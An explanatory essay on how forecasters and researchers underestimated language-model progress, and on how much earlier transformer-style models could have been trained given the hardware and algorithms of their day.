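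In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued on more philosophical grounds that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends by them. They held that this intent usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes one person's place. When the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

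Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no language model trained only on text could solve the problem. This prediction was wrong: GPT-3, announced some weeks before their paper appeared at a conference that July, got every two-digit addition in its test right. Their claim about meaning still stands, but largely because they defined meaning in a way that no test score could refute the claim. They also accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, and developers now also train leading models on images and human judgements.

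In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. LeCun believed that no text explains this. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. People had written about his example online by then, but the models could also handle variations on it. Stories about spilled drinks and bumped tables probably contain enough indirect evidence for a model to learn this.

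LeCun's broader complaint, that people and animals learn about the world far more efficiently, is still valid. Amodei conceded to Patel that pretraining uses trillions of tokens while people never see trillions of words, and called this "a genuine puzzle". He guessed that the difference might not matter, because pretraining may do part of what evolution did for the human brain.

Even people who knew GPT-3 well could be pessimistic. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". AI's results in mathematics refute this forecast for language models in general, but it is harder to judge whether it was wrong about size alone, because those results also depended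 on reinforcement learning.

### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys and tournaments avoid some of this selection, because the organizers record everyone's answers before the outcome is known. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their median estimates were that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and writing a bestselling book by 2049. The first estimate was about right, but the second was roughly four years too late, since ChatGPT could write a decent school essay in 2022.

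Researchers' longer-range forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. In one survey, respondents gave on average a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of all jobs 120 years away. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2059 or 2060. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and a 13-year revision in a single year suggests that they surprised many researchers.

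In August 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind began predicting the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, set up the contest, which had a $5,000 prize pool for each test. One test was MATH, a set of competition math problems from Steinhardt's group. When the group released it, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

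*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The best score on MATH had been 6.9% in 2021. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions, forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

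Google published the record MATH score on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their forecast for the following year would then have been too low. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI. It gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

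The same forecasters were too optimistic about adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of whether a program can classify small pictures that someone has altered to fool it. They overestimated how robust image classifiers would become, even though they underestimated what models could do.

Forecasts improved after this shock. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. These results cover only two questions, and Steinhardt noted that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't.

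The largest record from before ChatGPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

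| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four events were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the events were closely connected, since better language models improved all four results. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

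The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant was less accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

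### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts have done better on some tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers estimates for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them young AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts. Annualized revenue is the rate at the end of the year.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
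| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because developers were competing hard on it. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

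*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress overall than actually occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, which they later revised to 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was one of the few things that grew faster than they had predicted.

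In 2026, most forecasters were still underestimating the pace of AI progress. In April and May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked forecasters to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

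Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, expected faster progress than most of its members but still underestimated it. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his estimates about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Three more gains of two points would bring the score to 10%, while three more doublings would bring it to 32%.

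Few people foresaw how fast AI would advance in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

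The leaders of AI companies made more accurate forecasts than most. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and estimates that things they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. They had better information than outsiders, but they also had products to sell, and a bias towards optimism will look like skill whenever progress is fast.

The choice of questions can also make progress look faster than it is. Researchers design tests that current models fail, developers then work on those tests, and forecasters are seldom asked about abilities that are hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. In January, its author had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the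 first group and one of the second.

By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably write a passable visual novel. It had arguably managed only one of the harder tasks, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, and it might have needed help writing the paper. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the number of milestones reached is, on its own, also consistent with the original probabilities. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, which the author attributed to poor reliability and judgement.

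## How much earlier the recipe could have worked

Language models improved faster than most forecasters expected, but they may still have arrived later than necessary. A well-informed team could have built a useful model years earlier if the field lacked only knowledge, but if it lacked hardware, the recipe arrived roughly on time. One way to find out is to work out which older machines could have trained a model whose training compute we roughly know, and with which methods.

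### The transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to translate between languages. Earlier neural translators used recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. Other researchers had already added attention, a mechanism that let these networks take information directly from any word of the original sentence while producing the translation. The transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrent part.

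Suppose a language model is processing the word "it" in "Anna dropped the glass because it was wet". For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

1. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token so far, called its query, key and value.
2. It compares the query for "it" with every token's key by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a good match.
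3. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It takes the weighted average of the values and adds the result to its representation of "it".

In symbols, if q is the query for "it", and k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, then

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j v_j$$

where d is the length of the lists. If "glass" scores 3, "Anna" scores 1 and the other four tokens score 0, the weights are 0.75 for "glass", 0.10 for "Anna" and about 0.04 for each of the rest. The representation of "it" now contains mostly information about the glass. Nobody writes rules about which words should match, because training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values. Each layer does this several times in parallel.

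The transformer suits graphics processors, which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. An LSTM can't process the second token until it has finished the first, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps. In training, a transformer can process all 1,000 tokens together, one layer at a time, and GPT-1 had only 12 layers. The drawback is that attention compares every token with every earlier one, which makes about half a million pairs for 1,000 tokens. Training an LSTM on many passages at once uses more of the processor's capacity, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps each passage takes.

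Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this kind of luck "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of Hooker's examples. Their main algorithms existed for decades before researchers could run them on chips designed for video games. The transformer may also have won the lottery. If so, its success doesn't show that attention is the only good way to model language, and an earlier inventor with different hardware might have found the transformer less useful.

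### Could an LSTM have done it?

LSTMs date from the 1990s, so if they could have done the same job, the field did not have to wait for the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much compute LSTMs and transformers of several sizes needed to reach the same loss. To reach 5.3 nats per token, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a better loss of 4.4 nats, it needed 29 times as much. The paper extrapolates this trend to a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets typical of 2017.

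The factor of 77 depends on a long extrapolation, because the transformers tested had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, compared with 117 million for GPT-1. The LSTMs had only one layer, although one layer did better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they counted operations rather than hours, and on graphics processors the LSTM's sequential steps would add time beyond that needed for the extra operations.

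Their result seems to conflict with Baidu's 2017 finding that a better design lowers the loss without changing how steeply it falls. But Baidu tested only recurrent language models, so its researchers could not have seen the difference a transformer makes.

A factor of 77 is large, but it doesn't make the transformer indispensable. The training compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, a field with only LSTMs would have reached a given loss about three years later, if slower progress had still attracted as much money. The delay would have been longer for later models. With 2023 budgets, the paper estimates that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was equivalent to using 352 times as much compute, or about four years of growth.

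Later designs also suggest that attention isn't essential. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text, as an LSTM does. In tests of models with up to about 3 billion parameters, it matched transformers about twice its size. But Gu and Dao had six more years of research to build on than researchers in 2017 did, and they wrote their program to run fast on graphics processors. Mamba shows that another good design was possible, but not that someone would have found it by 2017.

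### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

BlueGene/L, which IBM built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at a cost of $290 million, was the world's most powerful computer from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight asked whether it could have trained GPT-2, which probably took about 10²¹ operations. The answer is one division:

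$$\frac{10^{21}}{2.8\times10^{14}\text{ per second}}\approx 3.6\text{ million seconds}\approx 41\text{ days}$$

OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute, but dynomight collected four estimates, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. At the machine's peak speed, training would have taken between 8 and 103 days. No program sustains peak speed, and at a more realistic 30% of it, the middle estimate of 41 days becomes about 140. That is still feasible for a national laboratory, and a later upgrade doubled the machine's speed.

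But the calculation assumes a transformer, which did not exist in 2005. If an LSTM needed 77 times as much compute, the run would have taken 29 years at 30% of peak throughput. It would probably have taken even longer, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute. The figure of 77 is based on a 2017 compute budget, and GPT-2 used several hundred times as much.

Limited memory would have made training awkward but not impossible. Each of the machine's 65,536 nodes had half a gigabyte. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, to store the parameter, its latest correction and some running averages. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have needed about 24 gigabytes, so programmers would have had to split each copy of the model across about fifty nodes and keep the nodes synchronized.

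Lacking smaller ideas could have caused just as much trouble. Dynomight lists several, including Adam, a method from 2014 for deciding how much to change each parameter after a batch. Gundlach and colleagues found it "nearly impossible" to scale up a transformer with the older method, stochastic gradient descent, when they used batches of more than 128 passages. A machine with tens of thousands of nodes needs large batches to keep them all busy. Another team later found settings that made the older method nearly as good as Adam, but someone in 2005 would have had to find them without knowing they existed.

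One of the blog's readers doubted that there was enough text in 2005. GPT-2's training set was 40 gigabytes, and a public imitation of it has about 9 billion tokens. By 2007 Google had trained its word-counting translation models on up to two trillion tokens, so at least one company had more than enough text. Selecting good text would have been harder. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to do this, and Reddit opened only in June 2005.

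The biggest obstacle was that nobody had a reason to try. Dynomight contrasts the problem with the Moon landing. In 1961, American engineers knew the physics of getting there and could estimate what it would take. In 2000, researchers didn't know how to make language models much better, how much that would cost, or how good the result would be. A laboratory that used BlueGene/L to study nuclear weapons was not going to give up the machine for months for such an uncertain project.

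To separate this kind of ignorance from a lack of technical ideas, the blogger dynomight imagines that civilization collapses and slowly rebuilds to its 2005 level. All people remember about language models is that 10²¹ operations and a huge amount of text are enough to train a statistical model that writes usefully. Dynomight guesses that they wouldn't wait until 2018 to build one. That seems right, since knowing that such a model is possible would justify years of looking for the right design. But the actual researchers of 2005 could learn this only by running smaller experiments, which became affordable as computing got cheaper.

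### What GPT-2 costs now

Reproducing an old model shows how much of its original cost came from the methods and machines of its time. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the prices then. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, trained a slightly better model for $73 in about three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, his GitHub write-up, reports this as a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years. By March 2026, a version trained on a different dataset took two hours and cost about $48, according to the project's GitHub page.

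"Better" here means a higher average score on 22 tests. Karpathy attributes the saving to hardware, software, algorithms and data together, but we can roughly divide it in two. Eight H100 chips can do at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at half that rate, three hours of training took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 25 times fewer than the estimate for GPT-2. The remaining factor of 24 comes from cheaper operations. Better methods and cheaper computing therefore contributed about equally, although the factor of 25 could be anywhere from 5 to 60, given the range of estimates for GPT-2.

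With the methods and data of January 2026, BlueGene/L could have trained a model of GPT-2's quality in five or six days at 30% of its peak speed. The hardware of 2005 was therefore sufficient, but a team using it would have needed the discoveries that other people made over the next twenty years.

Many of those discoveries concern the choice of text. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newest model design and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

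Multiplying these gives 44, but the newest text and recipe together saved only about a factor of 15. Newer text was also not always better. The Pile, which mixed web pages with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older imitation of GPT-2's training text, probably because the tests were mostly questions in ordinary English.

Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from carefully chosen text, because they have the capacity to learn from almost any text. They also think their measurements understate the value of changes to the model. Many of those changes mainly made more compute usable by keeping large training runs from breaking down.

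### A small team in 2018

In a late-2025 interview, which TeamDay's *John Schulman* summarizes, Schulman said that a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. He mentioned nanoGPT, a program one person wrote for training small GPT models on one machine.

The hardware of 2019 gives this some support. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times as many as GPT-2. At GPT-2's price per operation, that would have cost about $13 million. If the team had known everything about training that researchers had published by 2025, and this had cut the compute by a factor of 15, as in Patel and Han's experiment, it would have needed about 2 × 10²² operations. That would have cost about $900,000 and taken five months on the 32 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-2. With Karpathy's factor of 25, it would have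 cost about half a million dollars and taken three months.

Such a model would also have fitted in memory. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model to train with 2 × 10²² operations has 13 billion parameters. Training it takes about 210 gigabytes of memory, and 32 TPU v3 chips had about 1,000 gigabytes in total. Tuning it would have added little to the compute needed, since OpenAI used less than 2% as much compute for InstructGPT as for pretraining GPT-3.

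A few people with a million dollars could therefore probably have matched GPT-3, and perhaps come close to GPT-3.5, which was a better model. They would have needed more than one machine, because eight such chips would have taken at least a year. The saving could also be smaller at GPT-3's scale, since both factors come from much smaller models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes one comparison at that scale, between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. With about the same training compute, gpt-oss-20b does much better on the MMLU exam questions.

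However, some of what makes recent training efficient was not available in 2018. Developers now train models partly on text that other models generated, and a team in 2018 had no better model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed.

TeamDay concludes that the barrier was "knowledge and conviction, not compute or team size", which is mostly fair for 2018. Researchers needed to know the right balance between model size and the amount of training text, which specialists got wrong as late as 2020. They also needed to know that a model can learn to follow instructions from a few thousand examples, and to expect that the result would be worth having. Even Schulman, who was working at OpenAI at the time, found GPT-2's abilities very surprising in 2019.

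In the same interview, Schulman called Universe, OpenAI's 2016 project to train AI agents on games and websites, a deeply correct idea that came a decade too early. OpenAI had the people, money and conviction to pursue it, but didn't yet have pretrained models that could interpret what was on the screen.

### Compute or ideas?

Researchers have tried to measure these savings for the whole field. The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that were true at every scale, a team in 2012 with the knowledge of 2023 could have matched a model trained with 2012 algorithms using a 22,000th of the compute.

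Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this factor by removing known improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 on small models, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for better text, better tokenization and other improvements still left the total below 100.

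They think that most of the missing efficiency appears only at large scale. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their extrapolation gives

$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{LSTM to transformer}}\times\underbrace{3.7}_{\text{Chinchilla's balance}}\times\underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}}\approx 3{,}400$$

Nearly all of this comes from two ideas, the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and text. With only 10¹⁶ operations, these two ideas and all the others together give a gain of about a factor of 20. A researcher in 2005 with an ordinary computer and a complete description of the transformer would have seen a useful improvement, but little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may even look worse than existing ones in small experiments but perform better in large ones.

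This makes it hard to separate the contribution of compute from that of ideas. If each year's transformers use more compute, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. The same models show no growth in efficiency when compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of "algorithmic progress" that uses the LSTM as its baseline therefore counts some of the growth in computing power as progress in ideas.

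The size of the yearly gain is also very uncertain. The published estimates that Epoch AI reviewed range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The reviewer's best guess is about 10-fold, including tuning, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He admits that this looks odd, because six years of gains at that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a millionfold improvement over GPT-2, and the two models are not so different in design. He thinks better data explains a large part of the gain. He also finds the evidence on scale persuasive but not conclusive, because Gundlach's group trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and extended the trend to training runs many thousands of times larger.

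Evidence from recent models points to a larger role for ideas. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's first study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His article also shows the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models falling over time. The same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models are far more capable than Llama but used less than three times as much compute.

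That doesn't mean Anthropic could have built them in 2024 with a little more money. Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which required good base models first. The figure for one training run also excludes the experiments laboratories run to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.
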